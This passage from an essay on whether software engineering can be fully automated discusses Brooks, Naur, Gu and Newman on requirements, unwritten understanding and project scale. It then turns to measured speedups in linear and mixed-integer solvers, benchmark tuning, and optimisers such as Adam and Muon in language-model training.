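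A more basic problem with using Brooks against full automation is that "essential" means inherent in the task, not that only a person can do it. His arithmetic limits the gains from a tool that helps people express their designs, but not those from a machine that also makes the designs. Brooks was writing about the AI of his time, chiefly expert systems, which applied rules that programmers had extracted from human experts. He did not consider a machine that could propose an entire design.

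His argument about requirements is harder to answer. He thought that deciding precisely what to build was the hardest part of building software, and that clients could not specify a modern system correctly before trying some versions of it, because they usually don't know which questions they need to answer. His remedy was rapid prototyping, which coding agents make much faster. The clinic could try a dozen booking systems in the time it once took to commission one. Its staff would still have to use them and report problems, but full automation in the strict sense allows for that. Engineers remain necessary only if someone with their skills has to turn those reports into requirements. Brooks called this the builder's most important job, so a machine that replaced engineers would also have to be good at asking clients questions.

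### Naur on the programmer's theory

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur went further than Brooks. He argued that the main product of programming is an understanding in the programmers' heads, which he called a theory, and that the code and documents are secondary. Someone who has the theory of a program can explain how each part relates to the world, justify how it is written, and see how best to change it.

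His main example is a compiler that one group of programmers wrote and another wanted to extend. The second group was highly motivated and had the full code, extensive notes on the design and access to the original authors. Even so, in several major cases it proposed additions that ignored what the existing structure could do and would have ruined its simplicity. The original authors saw the problem immediately and suggested simple solutions within the structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the authors' advice. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but haphazard additions had made it useless.

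The clinic could have the same trouble. Suppose its system leaves ten minutes free after every fourth appointment so the doctor can write up notes, but nobody recorded the reason. A newcomer asked to fit in more patients might remove the gap. Every test would still pass, but the doctor would fall behind by eleven o'clock.

Naur argued that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program continues to run. He called it "strictly impossible" to recover the theory from documents alone, and thought a new team would usually do better to discard the code and start again. His reason was that a programmer must recognise when a new demand resembles something the program already does. He thought nobody could express such similarities as rules, just as nobody could for the similarities between faces, tunes or tastes of wine.

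His choice of faces now supports the opposite side, because neural networks have learned to recognise them from examples, without anyone writing the rules. A machine might still acquire a programmer's understanding even if rules cannot capture it, as Naur may well be right to argue. His evidence is also thin for such a strong claim. He criticises advocates of programming methods for not running controlled experiments, but his own case rests on two stories, one about the compiler and one about an industrial monitoring system of about 200,000 lines.

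Code also probably carries more of the theory than Naur claimed. The blogger codepoetics, in *Holding A Theory*, at first took him to mean that a program's structure reflects the theory behind it, and was disappointed to find on rereading that he meant something in programmers' minds. If the first idea is closer to the truth, a good enough reader could recover much of the theory from the code, but not why the doctor needs ten minutes. A machine could learn that by asking or by being present when the clinic explained it, but it would have to remember the explanation.

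### Work that has no ready measure

Gu and colleagues update the narrow version of the argument. One of the tasks they list beyond writing new code is making existing code faster, which should suit optimisation well because speed is a number. Their example is the engine that runs JavaScript programs in Google's Chrome browser, which became 20 times faster through coordinated changes to several layers of the system. Before the engineers could improve its performance, they had to build tools to measure it on representative tasks. Speed must also be balanced against memory use and readability, and the right balance depends on matters outside the code, such as the hardware. Gu and colleagues therefore think that a high degree of autonomy may be undesirable in many such cases.

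Testing also has measures, such as coverage, which is the proportion of the code that the tests run, and the mutation score. To calculate the mutation score, a tool plants small faults in the program, perhaps by changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" in the check for double bookings, and counts how many make a test fail. These measures are useful, but they only compare the tests with the code. If nobody at the clinic thought to say that the software must not refuse patients who had missed an appointment, both the code and the tests may omit the rule, and a perfect mutation score would not reveal the omission.

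In MIT's account of the work, Gu complains that the tests that models write for him tend to be superficial. He adds that each company's codebase is different, so a model trained on public code may break the company's conventions or call functions that don't exist. He would like models to mark low-confidence parts of their code and request input from the user when they need it.

These complaints date from 2025, and some have probably weakened faster than others. An agent that runs its code finds out at once if a function does not exist, because the program stops with an error. A superficial test is harder to detect because it passes, which reassures people that the code works.

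The researchers present all this as a research agenda and do not claim that the obstacles are permanent. *Position* (Gu, Jain and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the paper, calls full automation "still a significant challenge". Solar-Lezama expects a series of results that each solve part of one problem. The researchers hope for a future in which people decide what to build and settle the difficult trade-offs while machines do most of the routine work. This closely matches the narrow version, but they offer it as a goal, and someone could share their view of the obstacles and still expect machines to take over the decisions too.

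### Newman on projects and tasks

Steve Newman, who helped to create the program that became Google Docs, argues in Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* that AI might be unable to do a project even if it could do every task in it. An engineer who finishes one task has also learned something about the codebase, found a trick for testing it, or picked up a small doubt that will later combine with twenty others and lead to a new approach. If a separate agent does each task and then loses its memory, none of this carries over to the next task, which would begin, in Naur's terms, with a new team.

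Newman compares two of his own projects. Three people built the first version of Google Docs in four months, or one person-year of work. They could keep the whole system in their heads and deal with problems as they came up. His later company, Scalyr, spent roughly 100 person-years on a system for analysing huge quantities of log data. Fixing faults one at a time would have been unsustainable there, so engineers had to study a month of incidents and find a single change that would prevent a whole category of them. When its largest customer left, Scalyr took months to settle on a new strategy and years to carry it out. Newman says the habits that worked on the small project would often have been harmful on the large one.

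Newman is replying to a forecast that an AI able to manage month-long projects could soon manage projects of any length by applying the same skills over and over. He thinks software engineering will not be fully automated until AI can lead projects of 100 person-years or more. Around autumn 2025, the best models succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about two hours. That length would have to double between 16 and 17 times to reach 100 person-years, or 200,000 working hours. If it doubles every seven months, his estimate is about 2035, plus a few years for AI to go from succeeding half the time to succeeding reliably. If it doubles every four months, his estimate is the early 2030s.

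The starting point has already moved. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR, the research organisation behind the measurements, lists a model at 16 hours or more, though it considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. From 16 hours, fewer than 14 doublings remain. Newman warns against taking his dates too seriously because they depend on a single graph. That graph covers tasks that a program can grade and that people do without already knowing the codebase, so it may not measure the skills he considers decisive.

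Much of Newman's case depends on agents forgetting what they learn. If developers give them a lasting and usable memory, the gap between tasks and projects should narrow, though judgement about strategy might remain scarce. His threshold of 100 person-years is also open to dispute, since the clinic's booking system might need only one or two. A reader who researches language models replied that projects in that field usually last three or four months, and that medium-sized ones could be automated by 2028. But "fully automatic" includes the largest systems, so the threshold is reasonable for the strict definition, even if most clients would be satisfied much earlier. Newman is pessimistic only about speed, since he expects full automation within about fifteen years.

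### Which premise each argument denies

Most of these arguments concern the fourth premise of the optimistic case, that automatic checks can distinguish good software from bad. All of them are consistent with optimisation methods continuing to improve and neural networks benefiting. No observation could refute the two theorems, so for those the last column lists evidence against the pessimist's inference from them.

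| Argument | What it denies | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| No free lunch (Wolpert and Macready) | Premise 3: optimisation can guide the search for programs | One method that finds good programs in many unrelated fields |
| Rice's theorem | Premise 4: automatic checks can tell whether software is good | Machines that routinely deliver large programs with proofs of the properties that matter |
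| All-or-nothing success (nielok) | Premise 3, for gradient descent only | Steady gains from gradient descent on long tasks with a single pass-or-fail result |
| Parnas on specifications | Premise 4, where nobody can write a trustworthy specification | Software for a wholly new purpose that works the first time, without engineers |
| Brooks on essential difficulty | Premise 4, because clients cannot state the objective in advance | Machines that draw out requirements as well as good engineers do |
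| Naur on theory building | Premise 4, because good changes depend on unwritten understanding | A machine that takes over an abandoned program and keeps its structure sound through years of changes |
| Gu and colleagues on work beyond new code | Premise 4, for current measures | Agents that complete large migrations in private codebases with no engineer checking |
| Newman in Second Thoughts | The step from automating tasks to automating all of software engineering | An agent that successfully leads a project of 100 person-years |

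## How much faster optimisation software has become, and why

The first premise of the optimistic case is that optimisation methods have improved steadily for decades and will go on improving. The claim about past improvement can be tested unusually cleanly with solvers, because people have kept old versions and can run old and new ones on the same problem and computer, so that any difference in running time comes from the software.

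In November 2002 Robert Bixby, who developed the original CPLEX solver and later co-founded its competitor Gurobi, began running the first version of CPLEX, from 1988, on a 2 GHz Pentium 4. He gave it a production-planning LP with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables, which it took 29.8 days to solve. The 1997 version of CPLEX needed 1.5 hours, and the 2003 version needed 59.1 seconds. Better software had cut the time by a factor of about 43,500 in 15 years, roughly halving it every year.

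Bixby presumably picked a model that showed the improvement well. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) quotes his more general estimate for linear programs, which covers roughly 1987 to 2001. He credited better algorithms with a factor of about a thousand and faster machines with another thousand.

For mixed-integer programs, Bixby compared successive versions of CPLEX from 1991 to 2007 on a library of 1,852 real models, with a limit of 30,000 seconds for each. Multiplying the gains between versions gives a 29,530-fold speedup. He continued the comparison with Gurobi, because its first version was about as fast as the last CPLEX in the series, and found a further 43.2-fold speedup from version 1.0 to 7.0. Together these make a speedup of about 1.3 million since 1991, or 1.8-fold a year, from software alone. By his estimate,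 a modern solver on a 1991 computer would be about 300 times faster than a 1991 solver on a modern computer.

### Old and new solvers on the same computer

Measuring progress by one company's products can exaggerate it, because the company's first version may have been weaker than what competitors already sold. Koch and colleagues therefore compared two teams of solvers. The old team was CPLEX, Xpress and MOSEK in versions from 2000 to 2003, and the new team was CPLEX, Gurobi, Xpress, MOSEK and COPT in versions from 2017 to 2020. The researchers used MOSEK and COPT only for the linear programs. For each problem, they recorded the time of the fastest solver in each team. Both teams ran on the same modern desktop computer.

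To measure the speedup from hardware separately, they ran the old CPLEX on 33 linear programs, using both a Pentium III typical of around 2001 and the modern computer. The modern computer was 21 times faster on average, with a range from 16 to nearly 47.

Both teams finished 56 of 60 linear programs and 105 of 339 mixed-integer programs within 24 hours. The first two columns below give the average speedup factors on these problems. The last column gives the constant yearly growth that would produce each factor in 20 years. For example, a factor of 50 is equivalent to about 22 percent a year, since 50^(1/20) is about 1.22.

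| Source of speed-up | Factor, about 2001–2020 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 20 | 16% |
| LP algorithms | 9 | 12% |
| MIP algorithms | 50 | 22% |
| Hardware and LP algorithms | 180 | 30% |
| Hardware and MIP algorithms | 1,000 | 41% |

The new solvers could use up to eight processor cores, while the old ones mostly used one. The speedup factors attributed to algorithms therefore probably include some benefit from newer hardware.

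They also leave out the problems that only the new solvers could solve. MIPLIB is a public library of mixed-integer problems from companies and universities, and its 2017 benchmark set contains 240 of them. The old solvers failed to finish 149 of these within a day, even on the modern computer. The new solvers solved the same 149 in 104 seconds on average. Koch and colleagues warn against dividing a day by 104 seconds to claim an 830-fold speed-up, because nobody knows how long the old solvers would have taken.

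### Why the published factors differ so much

Estimates of the speedup for mixed-integer programs range from a few dozen times to over a million, partly because they cover different periods. But even estimates for the same period differ. Andrea Lodi compared the same first and last versions of CPLEX as Bixby did, and Koch and colleagues report his result alongside their own.

| Measurement | Period | Factor | Growth per year |
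|---|---|---|---|
| Bixby, product of all steps | 1991–2017 | 1.3 million | 80% |
| Bixby, CPLEX steps only | 1991–2007 | 29,530 | 90% |
| Lodi, first version against last | 1991–2007 | 67.9 | 30% |
| Koch and colleagues, problems both teams solved | 2001–2020 | 50 | 22% |
| The same teams on MIPLIB 2017, limit of one hour | 2001–2020 | 37 | 20% |
| The same teams on MIPLIB 2017, limit of 24 hours | 2001–2020 | 335 | 34% |

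If Bixby and Lodi had averaged over the same models in the same way, the intermediate versions would have cancelled out, since (t₁/t₂) × (t₂/t₃) = t₁/t₃. The steps in Bixby's chain therefore probably used different sets of models, each leaving out those that had become too easy or were still too hard. Suppose version 2 solves model A 100 times faster than version 1, which makes A too easy to include in the next comparison. Version 3 then solves model B, which version 1 could never finish, 100 times faster than version 2. Multiplying the two steps gives a factor of 10,000, although nobody has timed any model that became 10,000 times faster to solve.

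Lodi's figure, by contrast, probably understates the speedup. Within 30,000 seconds, the 1991 version solved only 15 percent of the models and the 2007 version solved 67 percent. If a comparison stops each run at 30,000 seconds, a problem that would have taken the old version a year counts as taking a little over eight hours.

The last two rows of the table, which use the same solvers and the same 240 problems, show how much the measured speed-up depends on the time limit. A problem that a team failed to finish counts as having taken exactly the limit. Some benchmarks penalise each failure by counting it as 10 or 100 times the limit. With a 24-hour limit and the 100-fold penalty, the speed-up factor rises to 8,125. Koch and colleagues conclude that anyone can inflate such a number almost at will. They prefer to report two separate figures, the speed-up on problems that both teams solved and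 the number of newly solvable problems.

Even the type of average matters. Suppose one problem goes from 100 seconds to 1 second and another stays at 100. The ordinary average falls from 100 to 50.5, which looks like a doubling of speed. The geometric mean falls from 100 to 10, which looks like a tenfold gain. The usual choice in this field, according to Mittelmann (2019), in *Benchmarking Optimization Software*, a talk he updated in March 2026, is a shifted geometric mean:

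[(c₁ + s)(c₂ + s) … (c_N + s)]^(1/N) − s,

where the c's are the solution times of the N problems and s is typically 10 seconds. The shift keeps differences between very short times from dominating. In the example it gives about 25 seconds, or a fourfold gain.

Bixby's 80 percent a year and Koch and colleagues' 22 percent measure different things. Bixby's series includes the 1990s, when the largest single jump occurred. It also follows one company's solver at a time, while the later study's old baseline uses the best of several competing solvers for each problem. Finally, Bixby multiplies the speedups from successive steps, while the later study compares old and new solvers directly on problems the old ones could finish. The difference in period explains only part of the gap, because Bixby's Gurobi steps alone, from 2009 to 2017, amount to about 60 percent a year.

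The choice of problems adds further uncertainty. People tend to contribute a problem to a library because it was hard to solve, and hard problems show the largest gains. In an earlier comparison of CPLEX versions from 1997 and 2002, the average speed-up was about 12, but it was 528 on models that had taken the older version more than 27 hours. But modellers also avoid formulations that current solvers cannot handle, so such problems are probably rarer in libraries than in the real world. Even on the most cautious reading the gain is large, since a solver that gets 20 percent faster each year is nearly 40 times faster after two decades.

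### Exchanging hardware between generations

Bixby calculated the trade-off between an old computer and an old solver. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) tested a similar trade-off by experiment for a related problem, SAT. SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause of a logical formula. It resembles a mixed-integer program in which every variable is 0 or 1 and there are constraints but no objective.

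The researchers ran three solvers from 2016 to 2019 on a computer from 1999, and three solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a computer from 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 problems. The new solvers on the old computer solved 77, 98 and 106 problems, and the old solvers on the new computer solved 71, 76 and 93. Each group had 124 problems that at least one of its three solvers could solve. In this test, twenty years of better software helped about as much as twenty years of better hardware.

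On the new computer, the new solvers solved between 188 and 195 problems. The gains from software and hardware also depend on each other. MapleSat19, which won a major competition in 2019, was the best solver on the new computer but the worst of the new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues have no good explanation but suspect that its developers had tuned it closely to modern hardware. Grasp, from 1996, gained almost nothing from twenty years of faster machines, solving 73 problems on the old computer and 76 on the new one.

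A side experiment separates the effect of a new idea from that of better programming. The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote several SAT solvers in the styles of different periods, without special programming tricks. On the 2019 computer, his basic backtracking solver solved 4 of the 200 problems, while his solver with conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from the late 1990s, solved 98. When this kind of solver reaches a contradiction, it works out which earlier choices caused it and records a new rule against that combination, so it avoids the same mistake in the rest of the search.

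Fichte and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for other problems or solvers. They also left out many recent competition problems because these were too large for the old computer. Still, their result gives reason to doubt that algorithms always improve faster than hardware. In the comparison by Koch and colleagues, algorithms contributed more than hardware to the speedup for mixed-integer programs, but less for linear programs.

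### Where the gains came from

Modern mixed-integer solvers still use branch and bound, but they do a lot of work to avoid branching. Presolve simplifies a problem before the search begins. In the bakery example with whole batches, the shop could sell at most 3.5 batches of buns. Because x, the number of batches of buns, must be a whole number, presolve would tighten the limit to x ≤ 3. The ordinary linear program then gives the whole-number answer (3, 1), so the solver never has to branch.

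Cutting planes are extra constraints that exclude fractional solutions without excluding any whole-number ones. Suppose the clinic has three possible appointments, and any two of them would need the same machine at the same time. If each variable is 1 when an appointment goes ahead, the constraints are

x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1, x₁ + x₃ ≤ 1.

A linear program that maximises the number of appointments sets every variable to a half, for a total of 1.5. Adding the three constraints and dividing by two gives x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1.5. But the total must be a whole number, so it can be at most 1. This new constraint rules out the half-appointments, so the solver again finishes without branching.

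Heuristics look for good solutions quickly, without any guarantee. One of the most effective, RINS, compares the best whole-number solution so far with the solution of the linear program. It fixes the variables on which they agree and searches for a better solution by changing the rest. Finding a good solution early saves work because the solver can discard every branch that cannot beat it.

In *Using a MIP Solver as a PDHG-Based MIP Heuristic* (2026), Rothberg, another of Gurobi's founders, reports that the current version of Gurobi has 26 types of cutting plane and 52 heuristics. He measured how far the best solution available at each stage was from the best one found in 10,000 seconds. On models that needed at least some branching, the average gap was 262 percent after presolve, 20 percent after one round of cuts and heuristics, and 1.8 percent when branching began.

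The linear programs inside the search can also be solved faster now, largely because solvers exploit sparsity. One that Koch and colleagues discuss has about 20 million constraints and 29 million variables, but each constraint involves only about five variables on average. Almost every entry in the table of coefficients is therefore zero, and a good solver neither stores the zeros nor calculates with them. At each step, the simplex algorithm solves a system of equations that differs only slightly from the previous one. According to *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), most solvers keep the system in a factored form that preserves the zeros, and update the factors instead of starting again.

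Nobody can say exactly how much each technique contributed, because the techniques interact and companies keep many of their methods secret. If presolve removes one variable, another rule may be able to remove two more, and if a developer switches one technique off, others partly make up for it. Together, the techniques have made the search smaller. For one problem, the number of branches that solvers had to examine fell from 28,354 to one. Of the 339 mixed-integer problems in the study by Koch and colleagues, the old team solved two without branching and the new team solved 25.

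### Forty years of unused theory

The largest speedup came from mathematics that was already decades old. In 1958, Ralph Gomory published an automatic method for generating cutting planes and proved that it would always finish. But implementations in the 1960s and 1970s failed in practice, and theorists found families of problems for which the number of cuts needed had no upper limit.

Researchers kept using the idea on particular problems. In 1954, Dantzig and two colleagues had solved a travelling salesman problem with 42 cities, using cuts they found by hand. The record rose to 120 cities in 1977, 2,392 in 1987 and 109,399 in 2017 (Grötschel and Nešetřil, 2023, in *The Mathematics of László Lovász*). Commercial solvers did not keep up with this research. According to Bixby, plain branch and bound remained their state of the art from 1975 to 1998.

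A version of CPLEX released in 1998 included many kinds of cuts, among them Gomory's, and better presolve and heuristics. It was almost ten times faster than the previous version. Bixby labels this jump "Mined Theoretical Backlog" on his chart. Grötschel and Nešetřil reproduce a later edition of the chart, which shows a total speedup of 3.5 million times from 1990 to 2019.

This history partly supports the optimist, because it shows that old theory can become valuable once someone combines it with good engineering. But part of the growth in the 1990s came from using up forty years of accumulated ideas, and later releases could not repeat that unless researchers had built up another stock. A yearly growth rate that includes 1998 is therefore a poor forecast for later years.

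### Stalls and restarts

Progress in linear programming (LP) software has twice seemed nearly over. According to Bixby, many people in the mid-1980s thought LP software had gone about as far as it could, although an airline's model with only 4,420 constraints and 6,711 variables still counted as unsolvable. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published a practical interior-point method, which moves through the middle of the region of allowed solutions instead of along its edges. Its successors made LP solvers much faster in the 1990s, and the simplex algorithm unexpectedly kept pace.

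The second stall came after about 2004. Bixby reported in 2017 that LP algorithms had improved little since then, and that slow linear programs were blocking about 2 percent of mixed-integer problems. Koch and colleagues also found little theoretical progress between 2001 and 2020, and attributed most of the ninefold gain to better engineering. They noted that no leading solver used GPUs, which perform thousands of simple calculations at once, because GPUs handle dense tables of numbers better than sparse ones.

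Researchers have since found a method that suits GPUs, the primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG). It starts from a guess and improves it in many quick steps, each of which mostly multiplies the table of coefficients by a list of numbers. It resembles gradient descent more than the simplex algorithm, and it avoids the factoring that GPUs do badly. In Mittelmann's tests on 65 linear programs, a version of PDHG for ordinary processors averaged 421 seconds, while a later implementation on a GPU averaged 41. By late 2025, the best GPU solver averaged 21 seconds on this set and the best solver for ordinary processors averaged 25, so GPUs were slightly faster on average but had not replaced the older methods.

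The benefits are clearer on enormous problems. In early 2026, one GPU solver handled a problem with more than 200 million variables in about 12 minutes. But no solver is reliable at this size. Mittelmann tried four solvers on twelve very large problems, and each failed on at least four of the problems. All four solvers failed on a model of shipping in the Mediterranean.

PDHG solutions are also less accurate. Rothberg found that their worst constraint violations were on average nearly a million times larger than those of traditional methods. A solution may violate many rules of the form "at most one of these two", which in the clinic's schedule could put two patients in one slot. When he replaced Gurobi's usual LP methods with PDHG to find good whole-number solutions, it gave no overall advantage on the MIPLIB problems he tested, although about 20 of 87 improved. An airline with very large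 models, however, got near-optimal schedules ten times faster.

Progress on mixed-integer programs has been steadier but also has gaps. Koch and colleagues list five problems from the 2003 edition of MIPLIB that remained unsolved when they wrote, despite considerable effort. They expect diminishing returns from faster computers. Only 14 of their mixed-integer problems took the old team of solvers between two and 24 hours. Giving the old solvers twelve times as long therefore hardly increased the number they could solve, and a computer twelve times as fast would have helped about as little. The remaining progress had to come from better algorithms, and each new algorithmic idea now helps a smaller share of problems.

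This makes the second half of the premise, that progress will continue, plausible but much less certain than the first. The paper that gave that warning also reported that every new release still brought significant improvements. Anyone who had declared LP finished in 1984 or 2004 would have been wrong. But nobody could have predicted from the earlier record when the next advance would come, or that it would depend on a different kind of chip.

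### Tuning to the benchmark

Solver companies advertise their benchmark results, so they have a reason to tune their products to the benchmark problems. Huang and colleagues call this the elephant in the room. Developers choose default settings, presolve rules and heuristics partly by testing them on public problem libraries such as MIPLIB, and a choice that works well there may work badly on a factory's confidential data. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that tuning to MIPLIB may have made their estimate of progress too high.

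A solver can rise in benchmark rankings without a new algorithm. *MindOpt Adapter for CPLEX* (2023) describes a tool that automatically chooses better settings for CPLEX. With these settings, CPLEX solved 232 of the 240 MIPLIB 2017 problems, more than any other solver at the time. Such tuning may help a customer whose problems resemble the benchmark, but the result does not show that CPLEX had improved on problems in general.

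The competition has also damaged the benchmarks. At a conference in 2018, Gurobi claimed to be 2.69 times faster than CPLEX and 5.51 times faster than Xpress on 99 of the MIPLIB 2017 problems, although only the full set of 240 counts as a benchmark. It apologised on the last day of the conference. IBM and FICO, which own CPLEX and Xpress, then asked Mittelmann to remove their results, and he left out Gurobi's too. His latest MIPLIB rankings include none of the three, so they cannot show which solver is best overall.

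The same talk contains a more direct test. Before running MIPLIB, Mittelmann shuffles the order of the constraints and variables in each problem. The shuffled problem is mathematically identical, but the solver may solve it differently, because the order often decides which of two equally good options it tries first. After a conference in October 2025, he shuffled the problems again and repeated the benchmark.

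| Solver | Average time before (seconds) | Average time after | Solved before (of 240) | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptVerse | 117 | 173 | 218 | 210 |
| COPT | 133 | 101 | 218 | 219 |
| HiGHS | 880 | 743 | 157 | 162 |
| SCIP | 1,175 | 1,003 | 128 | 136 |

OptVerse, a solver from the Chinese company Huawei, had been the fastest before the reshuffle. Afterwards it took 48 percent longer, while the other three solvers took less time. We would expect this if its developers had tuned it to the earlier order. But the solver versions also changed between the two tests, so the newer OptVerse might have been slower for some other reason, and the newer COPT might have been better. A fair test would run identical versions on several orders.

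Mittelmann also keeps 16 of his 65 linear programs secret. OptVerse took 1.74 times as long as the fastest solver on the 49 public ones and 2.08 times as long on the full set, while COPT's ratio fell slightly, from 1.25 to 1.19. This again suggests some tuning of OptVerse to the public problems, though the secret ones may also differ in kind.

Differences of this size can easily decide a ranking, but they are much too small to explain a fifty-fold speed-up or the 149 problems that went from unsolvable to solvable. Tuning is therefore a reason to distrust solver rankings and to lower estimates of the long-term gains somewhat, but not to doubt that those gains are large.

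### What someone has to write down first

Every measurement so far starts from a file that already contains the variables, objective and constraints. Producing that file can be most of the work. Bixby recalls that in the 1970s, when companies became interested in large planning models, a typical application took three or four years to build and often failed. Solvers were too slow, and the data were hard to obtain. The revival of the 1990s came after businesses had installed systems that stored their orders, stock and production in a usable form.

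He also describes a company that needed a weekly schedule for one factory, its stock, its trucks and its wholesalers. The first full model included rules about grouping production runs and using trucks, and the solver could not find good schedules. The modellers then learned from the people who did the scheduling that they decided first what to produce. The modellers imitated this step with a heuristic, fixed the variables it determined, and left the remaining decisions to the solver. The 1997 version of CPLEX needed nearly an hour and 489,870 branches for this reduced problem. The 2007 version added 215 cuts and finished in under a second, with 12 branches. Later solvers took about 100 seconds on the original full model, and the result was 20 percent better.

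Optimisation took over some human work here. People no longer have to break the problem into stages, and the solver finds better schedules than people and solver did together. An optimist can fairly expect more of this. But people still had to work out that production runs have to be grouped, and decide that the company should minimise the stock left at the end of each day. A solver finds the best answer to the problem it is given, but Huang and colleagues point out that two modellers may turn the same situation into quite different optimisation problems, with different variables and approximations.

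The record therefore supports premise 1 for linear and mixed-integer programs, where the objective is exact and the class of problems has stayed the same for decades. It does not measure how fast neural network training improves, or progress on problems that nobody has formalised, which a benchmark cannot include. Faster solvers would help the clinic assign its appointments, but would not help it specify the rest of its booking system.

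## Whether better optimisation produced the models that write code

The second premise of the optimistic case is that improvements in optimisation carry over to the training of neural networks. Most improvements in solvers do not, because presolve, cutting planes and branching exploit linear constraints and whole-number variables, and training a network usually involves neither. A looser version of the premise might still be true, since training is also an optimisation problem, and better methods of solving it might explain why language models can now write code.

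### How developers train a language model

A language model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, that could come next. Developers start with random weights and a huge collection of text, and adjust the weights to reduce the loss:

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ log p_θ(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}).

Here θ is the list of weights, x₁ to x_T are the tokens of the text, and the sum runs over every position t. The loss is low when the model gives high probabilities to the tokens that came next. Suppose the text contains the program "if x ≤ y then y, otherwise x", and the model has read as far as "then". If it gives "y" a probability of 0.5, this token adds 0.69 to the sum, but at a probability of 0.9 it adds only 0.11. Such tokens are easier to predict with some grasp of what the program is for, which is presumably why models trained this way learn to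 write code.

Calculating the loss on the whole collection at every step would take far too long, so each step uses a small random batch. The gradient g lists the slope of the batch's loss for each weight. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then makes the update

θ ← θ − ηg,

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. This is the rule that moved w towards 3 in the earlier example, applied to billions of weights at once.

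### What Adam and Muon change

Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published in 2014, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
θ ← θ − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε).

The constants β₁ and β₂, often 0.9 and 0.999, control how slowly the averages change, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Both averages start at zero, so after t steps Adam corrects them with m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ). The first average smooths out differences between batches, and dividing by √v̂ + ε gives each weight its own step size. Suppose η is 0.001 and two weights have steady gradients of 100 and 0.01. SGD moves the first by 0.1 and the second by 0.00001, while Adam moves both by about 0.001. A common variant, AdamW, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

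Muon, which Keller Jordan and collaborators introduced in 2024, updates a whole table of weights W together:

M ← μM + G
M = UΣVᵀ
W ← W − ηUVᵀ.

G is the table of gradients, and M is a running total in which older gradients count for less. The second line splits M into separate patterns of change, with their strengths in Σ. Muon then drops Σ, which gives every pattern the same strength. For example, suppose M has the rows (1.01, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.01). M then combines a pattern of strength 2, which changes all four weights alike, with a pattern of strength 0.02, which raises the two diagonal weights and lowers the other two. If the gradients stayed constant, Adam would move all four weights equally and lose the weak pattern. Muon makes the two patterns equally strong, so their effects on the off-diagonal weights cancel and only the diagonal weights move.

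### Why training is unlike a linear program

Unlike the simplex algorithm, gradient descent can fail to reach the best solution, because a network's loss is non-convex. For example, a network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and should output 1 for an input of 1, has the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)². The loss is zero at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but 1 at (0, 0), halfway between them, whereas in a linear program every point between two best solutions is equally good. The slope at (0, 0) is also zero in every direction, so gradient descent that started there would never move.

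Nobody can prove that a large network's weights are the best possible. Text is never fully predictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss. Researchers can only estimate this minimum by fitting curves to the results of training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a minimum of 1.9 and cites a replication that produced values from 1.68 to 2.01.

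The solution also serves a different purpose. The clinic uses the appointment schedule that the solver produces. A network that had memorised its training text would have a very low loss but be nearly useless, so developers measure the loss on text they have held back. Even that is only an indirect measure of what they want, since the clinic does not care how well a model predicts web pages.

### Measuring progress in training

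For language models, researchers can measure progress by fixing the loss and estimating how much less computation newer methods need to reach it. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, did this with results for 231 models, using a scaling law that predicts a model's loss from its size:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, E is the floor, and the other letters are constants estimated from data. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods have the same effect as increasing N and D, each by a constant percentage per year, and estimated both percentages.

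Ho and colleagues found that the computation needed for a language model to reach a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, this is a 22,000-fold reduction. Over the same years, developers increased the computation they used about a million-fold. Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in performance to this increase, and 5 to 40 percent to better algorithms.

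The 22,000-fold saving comes from a fitted trend, and no comparison in their data shows a saving that large. Their method also cannot separate better optimisers from better network designs or better training text. All three count as algorithmic progress because they reduce the computation needed.

### What a better optimiser is worth

Gundlach and colleagues tried to break the total into parts by experiment. They trained small networks of 3.6 million weights, changed one component at a time, and measured the computation needed to reach the same loss.

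| Change | Saving in computation |
|---|---|
| Normalising the numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67-fold |
| A newer way of encoding the position of each token | 1.44-fold |
| A newer activation function, the curve applied inside each layer | 1.17-fold |
| The best learning-rate schedule of three instead of the worst | Under 1.05-fold |

The choice between Adam and AdamW made a negligible difference. The savings also overlapped. The researchers' modern network gave a combined saving of 7.9-fold over an older design, although multiplying the separate effects predicted 21.7-fold. They suggest that an old part performs worse in a modern network than it did in its original setting.

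The figure for AdamW depends heavily on tuning. A 2025 study that Gundlach and colleagues cite found only a small gap between AdamW and SGD once SGD had the right settings, although researchers had long believed that SGD was inherently worse for this kind of network. A training run may do badly because of a poor optimiser or just a poorly chosen learning rate.

However, a count of computation leaves out part of Adam's benefit. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up training with SGD when each batch held more than 128 examples. Large batches let developers divide the work among many chips, so an optimiser that works with large batches may make a large training run practical even if it saves little computation.

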